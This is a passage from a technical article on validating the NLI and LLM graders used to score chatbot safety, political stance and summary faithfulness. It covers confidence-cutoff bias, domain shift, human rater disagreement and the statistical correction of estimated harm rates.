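A safety grader also needs the reverse test, which pairs the real responses with an irrelevant hypothesis such as "This response is about gardening." If this hypothesis separates harmful responses from harmless ones nearly as well as the real one does, the grader's scores depend largely on something like hostile vocabulary rather than on the hypothesis. The hypothesis "This text is misandric" succeeded at finding hostility to migrants, which suggests that this problem can occur.

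Next, the evaluator rewords the hypothesis in four or five ways and then negates it. "This response declines the request" and "This response does not decline the request" can't both be true of the same response. The grader may reasonably label both neutral if the response is unclear, so this test should use only clear cases.

The last step is to edit the responses. Some edits should preserve the meaning, such as paraphrasing a sentence, removing an apology or replacing words that also appear in the hypothesis. Others should change the property with as few words as possible, for example by turning "take two tablets" into "take twenty tablets". These results would disqualify a grader:

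| Test | Disqualifying result |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text as the response | Harmless texts often pass the cutoff, and no other cutoff separates them from real cases |
| Wrong source for a claim | The scores predict the original labels nearly as well as with the right source |
| Irrelevant hypothesis | It identifies the property nearly as well as the real one |
| Reworded hypothesis | The ranking of responses changes substantially, or a different model comes out safer |
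| Negated hypothesis | The grader often accepts both versions for the same response |
| Edited response | Harmless edits change the score as much as edits that change the property |

If scores differ by a constant amount between wordings, the evaluator can still use the grader by choosing a separate cutoff for each wording, but cannot compare raw scores for different properties. A grader that fails only when responses restate the request might still be usable on other responses, if the evaluator can identify in advance which ones restate it.

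A person should check the edits before anyone interprets the results. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 of GPT-4o's edits that another model had approved and found that six had changed the correct label. At that error rate, a few large score changes after supposedly harmless edits may be correct responses to a change in meaning.

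## Testing the grader on the kind of text it will grade

A grader that avoids shortcuts on one kind of text can still fail on another. Domain shift, the difference between the texts a model was trained on and the texts it grades, is large for NLI models that grade chatbots. Workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI to fit a label, but chatbots don't write their answers that way. When a user asks whether taxes should rise, a chatbot may agree under certain conditions, list arguments on both sides, decline to give an opinion or drift into the history of taxation.

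Some real answers are stranger than that. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) asked language models to respond to the statement that mothers may have careers but their first duty is to be homemakers. GPT-2 replied with a remark about women entrepreneurs and not hiring "a white male". Another statement was that a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit. A small version of GPT-3 replied that this was "no longer considered true", then added that only organizations willing to deliver a profit should have social responsibility as a goal.

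Domain shift can make the grader's labels harder to apply or introduce texts for which none of them is correct. Research on political stance shows how much the second problem matters.

### What an accuracy of 97% covered

Feng and colleagues measured the political leanings of 14 language models using the 62 statements of the Political Compass. For models that generate text, they used BART-MNLI to classify each response as entailing either agreement or disagreement with the statement, with no third label.

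To check the grader, three annotators read 110 randomly chosen responses. They found a clear stance in 80, and BART-MNLI labelled 97% of those correctly (95% confidence interval about 91% to 99%). The annotators agreed well with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.85. These results are good evidence that BART-MNLI can tell plain agreement from plain disagreement.

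The other 30 responses had no clear stance, so both labels were wrong for them. If all 30 count as errors, accuracy falls to 78 out of 110, or about 71%.

However, Feng and colleagues discarded responses on which BART-MNLI's confidence was below 0.9, because its confidence averaged 0.90 on the clear responses and 0.76 on the unclear ones. This probably removed many of the unclear responses, but the averages don't show how many remained. It almost certainly removed some clear responses too, since their average was right at the cutoff. An evaluator needs to know the accuracy on responses that pass the filter, which the 97% figure doesn't measure.

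An irrelevant response can pass such a filter because of how the software calculates confidence. Feng and colleagues used the Hugging Face zero-shot tool, which by default compares only the entailment logits of the candidate labels and makes their scores sum to one. Suppose a rambling response gets an entailment logit of −3 for agreement and −6 for disagreement. Agreement then scores $e^{-3}/(e^{-3} + e^{-6})$, or 0.95, even if the model classifies both hypotheses as neutral. SelfCheckGPT's formula has the same flaw.

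### The same classifier on different answers

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried Feng and colleagues' method on answers from eleven models, including base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. They used 89 political statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. They gave each model three versions of each statement, asked about each version in ten ways, and ran every prompt three times, which produced 88,110 answers in total.

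Two of the researchers labelled 264 randomly chosen answers as agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated, with a kappa of 0.68, and settled disagreements by discussion. BART-MNLI did poorly on this test set, so one researcher labelled another 1,320 answers, four for each combination of model and prompt, and the team fine-tuned the classifier on them. At a confidence cutoff of 0.9, fine-tuning roughly doubled the classifier's macro F1 to 0.93, and about five times as many answers passed the cutoff. The cutoff still removed about a third of the full dataset, so the original BART-MNLI must have kept only about one answer in eight.

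The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they tested different things:

| | Feng and colleagues | Faulborn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Agree, disagree | Agree, disagree, neutral, unrelated |
| Answers behind the main score | 80 that people found clear | Those above the classifier's cutoff, from 264 |
| Measure | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
| Result for BART-MNLI | 97% | About half of 0.93 |

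A grader could get a perfect score on the first test and fail the second. Suppose a grader always recognises agreement and disagreement, but has only those two labels and splits neutral and unrelated answers evenly between them. Its macro F1 would be 0.34 on the mix of answers behind Faulborn and colleagues' published scores. The two studies also used different models, and base models often continue a text instead of answering it. Neither study shows how much each difference contributed.

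The 0.93 needs the same scrutiny as the 97%. Faulborn and colleagues' class counts add up to 182, so the score apparently covers only the 69% of test answers that passed the cutoff. The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the classifier's labels:

| Label | Answers with this label, according to people | Answers given this label by the classifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 55 | 51 | 49 |
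| Disagree | 39 | 44 | 38 |
| Neutral | 46 | 41 | 41 |
| Unrelated | 42 | 46 | 42 |
| Total | 182 | 182 | 170 |

If the 82 discarded answers counted as errors, accuracy would be 64% (170 out of 264). This is a pessimistic lower bound, because the classifier had a suitable label for each discarded answer and may often have chosen it.

Even among the retained answers, small errors can change the result. Faulborn and colleagues measure net agreement as the number of agreeing answers minus the number of disagreeing ones, divided by all answers except the unrelated ones. Net agreement is (55 − 39) / 140, or 0.11, using the human labels and (51 − 44) / 136, or 0.05, using the classifier's. The gap could be due to chance in such a small sample. Their final bias score compares net agreement on left-wing statements with net agreement on right-wing ones, so an error that affected both equally would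 cancel out.

### How discarding answers biases the estimate

Discarding uncertain answers makes the remaining labels more accurate, but the remaining answers may no longer represent the model. Let $a$, $d$ and $n$ be the shares of a model's answers that agree, disagree and stay neutral, and let $r_a$, $r_d$ and $r_n$ be the fractions of each kind that pass the cutoff. If the grader labels the retained answers perfectly, the measured net agreement is

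$$\hat{s} = \frac{r_a a - r_d d}{r_a a + r_d d + r_n n}$$

This equals the true value, $a - d$, if the three fractions are the same. They usually won't be, because a hedged answer is harder to classify than "I strongly agree". Suppose the grader keeps 90% of clear answers but only 30% of hedged ones, and two models each give 100 answers:

| | Agree | Disagree | Hedged | Net agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
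| Cautious model, all answers | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Cautious model, retained answers | 27 | 9 | 18 | 0.33 |
| Outspoken model, all answers | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Outspoken model, retained answers | 54 | 18 | 6 | 0.46 |

The cautious model's score rises by two thirds and the outspoken model's by much less, so the models look more alike than they are. A filter that removed every hedged answer would give both a score of 0.50. That score can be useful as a measure of the direction of the opinions a model expresses, but it does not measure how often the model expresses one.

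The filter can also make a chatbot with no lean appear to have one. A chatbot might agree bluntly but disagree politely, adding a sentence or two about the merits of the other view. If it agreed with 20 statements and disagreed with 20, and the grader kept 95% of the agreements and 60% of the disagreements, 19 agreements and 12 disagreements would remain. Net agreement would be 0.23 instead of zero.

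An evaluator can calculate the limits of this bias. If a fraction $q$ of relevant answers is missing and the measured net agreement is $\hat{s}$, the true value lies between $(1-q)\hat{s} - q$ and $(1-q)\hat{s} + q$. With a third missing and a measured value of −0.30, the range is −0.53 to 0.13, so the true value could be negative or positive. The extremes are unlikely, since every missing answer would have to take the same side. Labelling a random sample of the discarded answers by hand would narrow the range considerably.

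The bias is especially hard to rule out when one group of models loses many more answers than another. Faulborn and colleagues report that a large portion of the base models' answers fell below the cutoff or were unrelated. The wide confidence intervals they give for these models come from resampling the retained answers, so they don't account for how the discarded answers differ. Losing hedged answers normally pushes a score away from zero, so that loss alone can't explain why the base models scored close to neutral. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a related problem with classifiers in general, where letting them abstain when unsure can widen the gap in accuracy between groups.

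Refusals cause the same kind of bias. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) used a DeBERTa NLI model to grade six language models' responses to 300 political prompts. DeepSeek Chat answered only 12.7% of them, and Chen left the refusals out of the political scores. DeepSeek's political score therefore rests on about 38 answers and covers only the subjects it did not refuse to discuss.

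Chen also tested the grader only on clear cases, twelve paragraphs each typical of one ideology. The NLI model gave nearly all of them scores above 0.95. But many of the prompts given to the six models under study asked for facts or historical explanations. The labels came in opposing pairs, such as "Supports Libertarianism" and "Supports Authoritarianism", whose scores summed to one, so the grader still had to score a neutral account of Chinese or Russian history as leaning one way. Chen found an authoritarian lean in all six models, which may partly reflect the subjects of the prompts. Nadeem and colleagues' grader, which multiplied confidence by a fixed weight, had no neutral label either.

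Newer studies tend to have more suitable labels. *IssueBench* (2025) uses a five-point scale with labels for neutral responses and for one-sided responses that briefly mention the other side. Its best classifier, a general language model, almost never mistook one side for the other, yet its macro F1 was only 0.77, so most of its errors must have involved neutral or hedged responses. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) uses a similar scale with a separate label for refusals.

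Even with better labels, researchers may be tempted to discard difficult cases. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, asking for each model's stance in seven ways. They excluded a post from a model's results if the stances conflicted too much. They analysed these cases separately, so readers can see how many there are, but the remaining results describe only the posts on which a model has a stable position.

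### Summaries from newer systems

Domain shift also affects groundedness, the property NLI is best suited to grade. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine sets of human-labelled news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the type of system that wrote them. The oldest systems came before the transformer, the design behind BERT and today's language models. The newest were fine-tuned versions of models such as BART and T5. The table shows balanced accuracy on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

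| Metric | Oldest systems | Early transformers | Newest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |
| ChatGPT, simple prompt | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

On average, the metrics scored about ten points lower on summaries from the newest systems than on those from the oldest, even though Tang and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each group. They explain that the old systems made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, while the newer ones made subtler errors. About 70% of the test summaries came from the oldest systems, so an overall average would favour QAFactEval, even though it did worse than QuestEval on summaries from the newest systems.

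The pattern did not hold for the one-sentence BBC summaries in XSum. SummaC-Conv scored 67.5 on the oldest systems and 67.0 on the newest, and QAFactEval improved from 60.5 to 65.9. The groups also came from different datasets with different annotators. When the same summary appeared in two datasets, the labels sometimes conflicted, and the researchers corrected 100 such cases. The drop on CNN summaries is therefore good evidence that a metric's accuracy depends on which system wrote the text, but it doesn't mean every newer system is harder to grade.

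The choice of cutoff also mattered. When each metric had to use one cutoff for all summaries from the newest systems, SummaC-Conv's score on the CNN summaries fell from 70.3 to 61.0, and its rank fell from first to last among the five metrics that don't use ChatGPT. The best cutoffs were higher for CNN summaries, which copy more of the article, than for XSum summaries, which reword it.

The newest systems tested in 2022 predate ChatGPT. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared the same checkers on AggreFact's newest group and on three sets of summaries written by large language models. The scores are again balanced accuracy.

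| Checker | AggreFact, newest systems | RAGTruth, news | TofuEval, meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, whole summary | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| AlignScore, separate claims | 73.9 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 62.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 |

AlignScore worked reasonably well on the older summaries but was close to chance on whole summaries by large language models. Dividing the summaries into claims helped on two of the three sets. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored about the same on the first three sets, perhaps because its training data came from a large language model. Its size, about twenty times that of AlignScore, may also be part of the reason.

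All three checkers did worst on FaithBench when they graded whole summaries, partly because it was designed to be hard. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries by ten language models and kept mainly those on which popular checkers disagreed. One of the checkers used for this selection was the T5-11B NLI model from *TRUE*. Its balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 50.6%, which is weak evidence of how it would do on ordinary summaries, much as ANLI scores understate a model's accuracy on ordinary pairs.

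The T5 model apparently accepted nearly every summary, including most of those with hallucinations or suspected hallucinations. Its macro F1 was 0.28. Because about two thirds of the summaries were in that group, a checker that accepted everything would have scored 0.25.

FaithBench also needed new labels. Its annotators used "benign" for unsupported details that readers would accept or welcome, such as correct background knowledge, and "questionable" for cases on which reasonable people might disagree. In about 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition. A grader whose only labels are "supported" and "unsupported" can't separate benign additions from other unsupported details, just as a two-label stance grader can't label a response neutral.

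### Adjusting the cutoff to local data

A small set of labels on the kind of text being graded can improve a cutoff, but how much it helps depends on the goal of the adjustment. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested this with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on text by six language models. Labelled examples from one model were used to adjust the checker, which then estimated the share of unsupported claims for the other five. The table gives the average error of those estimates in percentage points.

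| Type of text | No adjustment | Correction for measured error rates | Cutoff chosen to match the true share | Cutoff chosen for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Text written from business data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Choosing the cutoff so that the checker flagged the right share of claims improved every estimate, while choosing it for balanced accuracy made them all worse. False alarms probably inflated the estimates, as they did for Judge A in Collot and colleagues' example.

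The correction for the checker's measured error rates helped with only one type of text. It assumes that the checker makes errors at the same rates on every model's output, and those rates were estimated from a single model's output. When that model was the most accurate of the six, its output contained few unsupported claims from which to estimate the rates, and the average error on CNN and Daily Mail summaries reached 66 points.

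Changing the cutoff can't correct errors in how the grader ranks texts. Godbole and Jia found that checkers tended to reject supported claims that reworded the source heavily and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of it. If one model paraphrases more than another, the same cutoff will penalise it more.

### What local training repairs, and its price

Fine-tuning a grader on examples of the text it will grade can change how it ranks answers as well as the cutoff, and it can add labels. Faulborn and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise neutral and unrelated answers from 1,320 examples. Labelling took more work than training, which ran for less than an hour on one graphics processor.

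Fewer labels may be enough if the model has already learned from similar text. Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024), in *Political DEBATE*, trained DeBERTa entailment models on more than 200,000 political documents covering over 800 classification tasks. They report that with 10 to 25 examples from a new task, the models outperform classifiers trained on hundreds or thousands. These models are a better starting point for grading stance than BART-MNLI, but political documents differ from chatbot answers, so an evaluator would still have to test the models on hedges and refusals.

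An experiment on conversations shows the benefit and the main risk of local training. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) built DECODE, a dataset of existing dialogues that people continued so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. They also collected conversations between people and chatbots, some of which ended with the chatbot contradicting itself. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on both sets, compared with 50% for guessing.

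| Training data | Input | Dialogues written by people | Conversations with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | One earlier message at a time | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| DECODE | One earlier message at a time | 93.2 | 84.7 |
| DECODE | Whole conversation | 96.9 | 70.0 |

Training on dialogues improved accuracy on both test sets when the model compared messages one pair at a time. The model that read whole conversations scored best on the kind of dialogue it was trained on, but worse than the ordinary NLI model on chatbot conversations. When the researchers deleted the earlier messages that made the last one a contradiction, it still reported a contradiction in about two thirds of the dialogues (34% accuracy). It had probably learned what people's deliberately contradictory messages look like.

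Half the dialogues in these tests contained a contradiction, which is far more than in normal use. The researchers also ran the best detector on every chatbot message in the conversations. It caught 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of the messages it flagged actually contained one. Its average score for each chatbot still correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions people found, so it was more useful for comparing chatbots than for judging single messages.

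The detector became much less reliable once the researchers used it to select a chatbot's replies. With one method of generating replies, the detector flagged 29.0% of them before this selection, and people found contradictions in 31.8%. After it, the detector flagged only 1.1%, but people still found contradictions in 25.6%. Selecting replies with the detector had also caused a domain shift, because the remaining errors were mostly ones it couldn't detect.

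A fine-tuned grader is a trained classifier, even if it began as an NLI model. Its labelled examples define the property as much as the hypothesis does, and its test score is valid only for text like the test set. Faulborn and colleagues drew their training and test answers from the same 89 statements and eleven models, so their score of 0.93 doesn't show how well the classifier would work on a new political issue or a model with a different style. A stricter test would use some statements and at least one model that were kept out of the training data.

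An evaluator who adds a new chatbot to a comparison should label a random sample of its answers, including the unclear ones, before trusting the chatbot's score. The report should give the grader's accuracy and the share of answers discarded for each chatbot separately. If the grader keeps 95% of one chatbot's answers and 60% of another's, the difference between their scores may come from which answers it discarded.

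## Measuring agreement with human judgments

Evaluators test a grader by comparing its labels with people's, but people often disagree with each other, even about entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether this disagreement is just noise, such as carelessness. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

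If the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each pair should cluster around one value. The researchers fitted the ratings with a single bell curve and with a mixture of several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but about 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the mixture's weight. For example, people split over whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force.

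In a smaller experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they compared single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when the premise was a whole paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase. But fatigue should scatter the ratings at random, which wouldn't explain why the evidence for separate clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. Raters of a chatbot's response still need to see the conversation, but an evaluator shouldn't expect that to settle their disagreements.

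Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. It has 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so the results describe contested cases rather than typical ones. Because disagreement couldn't be treated as a sign of carelessness, they mixed in pairs with obvious answers and blocked workers who got too many of those wrong.

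The new annotators' majority label differed from the original label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. One caption described a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five original annotators thought it entailed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. In that case, the original label depended on which five people were asked, and collecting more labels corrected it. The new annotators remained divided on other pairs, such as one where they split 50–50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute "is falling to safety".

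### Model probabilities and the spread of opinion

Training rewards an NLI model for predicting annotators' labels, so its three probabilities could in principle match the shares of people who choose each label. ChaosNLI makes it possible to check. If $p$ is the set of human shares, $q$ the model's probabilities and $m$ the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon distance between them is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)}$$

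KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are identical. For comparison, Nie and colleagues took 200 pairs from each dataset and had a second group of people give each pair another 100 labels.

| Compared with the first 100 people | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Second group of 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 |
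| BART | 0.220 | 0.317 |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.221 | 0.311 |
| Equal probability for every label | 0.383 | 0.302 |

On the MNLI pairs, both models' predictions were slightly further from people's opinions than a rule that gives every label a probability of one third. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a similar mismatch with BERT, which sometimes put most of its probability on one label when people were divided and spread it across labels when they agreed.

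Madaan and colleagues tested six Llama and Mistral models, with 7 to 405 billion parameters, on five NLI benchmarks: SNLI, MNLI, ANLI, HANS and αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two events better explains a story. On the three benchmarks with ChaosNLI labels, the distance between model and human distributions fell with model size and further training, but it remained much greater than the distance between two groups of people. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, chose the majority label for 70% of the contested MNLI pairs and 67% of the contested SNLI pairs. The majority of the second human group chose it for 86% and 94%, respectively.

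Combining many models doesn't close the gap. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 language models for one label each on 1,000 ChaosNLI pairs per dataset, and used the shares of those labels to estimate the human shares. They then worked out how many randomly chosen people would give an equally good estimate. If $h_l$ is the share of people who choose label $l$, the expected squared error of an estimate from $m$ people is

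$$\frac{1 - \sum_l h_l^2}{m}$$

If the shares of people who would choose each label are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one person's label has an expected error of 0.54, and the average of three people's labels has an expected error of 0.18. Together, the 32 models were as accurate as 2.3 people on MNLI and 3.75 on SNLI. A different panel of 32 models, tested on online comments rated for toxicity, was as accurate as about 1.5 people. Adding more models would barely help because they tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers project limits of 2.4 people for MNLI and 4.0 for SNLI.

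An evaluator therefore shouldn't take an entailment score of 0.6 to mean that 60% of people would choose entailment. If the spread of opinion matters, the evaluator has to ask people.

### Disagreement about harm and values

Many disagreements about entailment concern the meaning of a word, and a stricter definition could settle them. Disagreements about harm can come from different values. Two people may agree on what a response says and what someone could do with it, yet disagree about whether a chatbot should have written it, because one gives more weight to personal freedom and the other to protecting people at risk. Using more raters, or more careful ones, would measure that disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

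*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had ratings from 104 people in the United States. Safety experts also labelled every conversation. The crowd's majority differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd's majority did in 4%.

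A grader that always matched the crowd's majority would therefore be 66% accurate by the experts' labels. The experts belonged to the team that wrote rating guidelines, so some of the gap may come from their knowledge of the rules rather than from a difference in values. "Unsafe" was also a broad label that included misinformation, taking sides on a controversial topic and promoting a brand. Whatever the cause, researchers who report 90% agreement "with humans" in a validation study need to specify who the raters were.

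In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in who disagrees. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests on a scale from 0 to 100, and deliberately overrepresented borderline requests. Opinions varied most on requests of medium to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. Ratings tended to be higher among people who had experienced more toxicity online and lower among people with more education.

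These patterns show that part of the disagreement is systematic, but the raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The share is small partly because most of the variation was between requests rather than people. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a demographically balanced panel captures every important difference of opinion. The raters also judged requests, so the results are weaker evidence of how people would judge a chatbot's responses to them.

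An evaluator can deal with such disagreement in two ways. One is to ask a narrower question, such as whether a response gives usable instructions for injuring someone, and train raters to apply a written definition. The result measures compliance with that definition, which is often what a developer needs. The other is to ask people for their own opinions and report the share who consider each response harmful. If an evaluator mixes the two, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is a rater's mistake or a sincere objection.

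### What level of agreement to expect

Because people disagree with each other, the natural benchmark for a grader is how well people agree on the same items, measured with the same statistic, rather than 100% agreement. Human agreement from another study isn't a suitable benchmark, because that study may have had easier items.

Even this comparison needs care, because a grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If a share $p$ of people would choose the more common of two labels for a response, two randomly chosen people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A grader that always picks the more common label agrees with a random person with probability $p$, which is higher unless $p$ is $1/2$ or $1$. It matches the majority of three random people with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$.

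| Share choosing the more common label | Two people agree | Best possible grader agrees with one person | Best possible grader agrees with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 51% | 55% | 57% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97% |

A grader can agree with individual raters more often than they agree with each other without being better than a typical person at spotting harm. It may just give fewer unusual ratings. Agreement between human raters is a useful reference point but not a strict upper limit. A fairer test is to compare both the grader and one held-out rater with the majority rating of the other raters.

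Majority labels from only a few people can also make a weak grader look as good as a crowd. On the contested MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, RoBERTa Large matched the original labels 67% of the time, and the majority vote of 100 people matched them 66% of the time. When the standard is instead the majority vote of a different 100 people, the crowd's score rises to 86% and the model's falls to 64%. This gap of about 22 points didn't appear with the original labels because they were too noisy.

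A majority label is also the same for a 51–49 split as for a unanimous vote. In ChaosNLI, accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. An evaluator should report results for unanimous and divided items separately. Dropping the divided items makes a grader look better, as it did in the stance study, where accuracy was 97% on clear responses. The dropped items may also include the borderline responses that a safety team most needs to assess.

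### Designing a validation study

The sample should come from the outputs that the grader will actually score, including responses from every model in the comparison. To include enough harmful responses, the evaluator can run the grader first and label a larger fraction of the responses it flags. Each labelled response then has to count for the number of responses it represents. Suppose the grader flags 800 of 10,000 responses:

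| | Responses | Labelled by people | Found harmful | Each one represents | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 9,200 | 460 | 4 | 20 | 80 |

The grader caught an estimated 320 of 400 harmful responses, so its sensitivity (the share of harmful responses it catches) is 0.80. Without the weights, its sensitivity would be 80 out of 84, or 0.95. Its specificity (the share of harmless responses it correctly passes) is 0.95 with the weights and 0.79 without.

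The sensitivity estimate is fragile because it depends on four missed cases. It would be 0.89 if the raters had found two and 0.67 if they had found eight. Labelling more of the unflagged responses near the cutoff would help, but the evaluator should also include low-scoring ones, since a grader can give a very low score to a response it should have flagged.

At least two people should label each response independently, without seeing the grader's score. They can settle disagreements by discussion or with a third rater, but the evaluator should keep the original labels to measure how well the human raters agree with each other. Including a few responses with obvious answers, as in ChaosNLI, helps identify raters who aren't paying attention.

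The evaluator needs to set aside part of the labelled data for a final test and can use the rest to choose the hypothesis and cutoff. Trying twenty wordings of the hypothesis and reporting the best score on the same data would exaggerate the grader's accuracy. If several models answered the same prompt, all their answers should go in the same part, so that the final test contains no prompts the evaluator used to choose the hypothesis or cutoff.

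A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because a grader might detect 95% of violent instructions but only 40% of fraud, and its overall sensitivity would then depend on how common each kind is. The report should give sensitivity and specificity for each category of harm and for each model under test, with confidence intervals. With 100 harmful responses and a sensitivity of 0.80, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points, so estimates for small categories will be very uncertain.

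### Correcting an estimated rate

In the example above, the evaluator can estimate the rate of harm directly from the weighted labels, without a formula. They give 400 harmful responses out of 10,000, or 4%, with a margin of error of about one point. A simple random sample of 660 responses would have a margin of about 1.5 points, so using the grader made the human labels more informative.

A correction becomes useful when the evaluator wants to apply known error rates to new outputs that nobody has labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of harmful responses, and let $Se$ and $Sp$ be the grader's sensitivity and specificity. As in the comparison of Judges A and B, the observed rate $p$ is

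$$p = Se \cdot \theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Collecting the terms with $\theta$ gives

$$p = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\theta + 1 - Sp$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The denominator is Youden's J, which also shrinks the measured difference between two models. If J is zero, the grader flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate.

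If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 and flags 8% of responses, the true rate of harmful responses is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. Out of 1,000 responses, 40 are harmful, and the grader flags 32 of them. It also flags 5% of the 960 harmless ones, or 48, so only 32 of its 80 flags (40%) are correct.

When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 1.4%, and if it were 0.97, 6.5%. Below 0.92, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that at least one of its inputs is wrong.

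The confidence interval therefore has to include uncertainty about the grader's error rates. If people labelled $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless responses to estimate these rates, and the grader then scored $n$ new responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

With 100 labelled harmful responses, 100 labelled harmless ones and 10,000 new responses, the estimate of 4% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the true rate could easily be zero or 9%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity with only 100 harmless responses. Labelling 2,000 would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points. Oversampling harmful responses is still the right way to measure how many of them the grader misses, but it does little to improve this estimate.

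Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. It removed most of the bias from one judge's estimates of six models' win rates. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

The correction can also be less precise than ignoring the grader and labelling new responses by hand. For a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that, unless both exceed about 0.85, the correction is not more precise at any true rate, given the same number of human labels. At 0.90, it is more precise only for true rates between about 17% and 83%. In the 4% example, the corrected estimate has about 2.4 times the variance of an estimate from a hand-labelled random sample. The main reason to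 use the correction for rare harm is therefore to reuse old labels.

### Comparing two models

The correction still works if the true rate of harm changes, but not if the grader's error rates change, so reusing one model's labels to compare it with another is risky.

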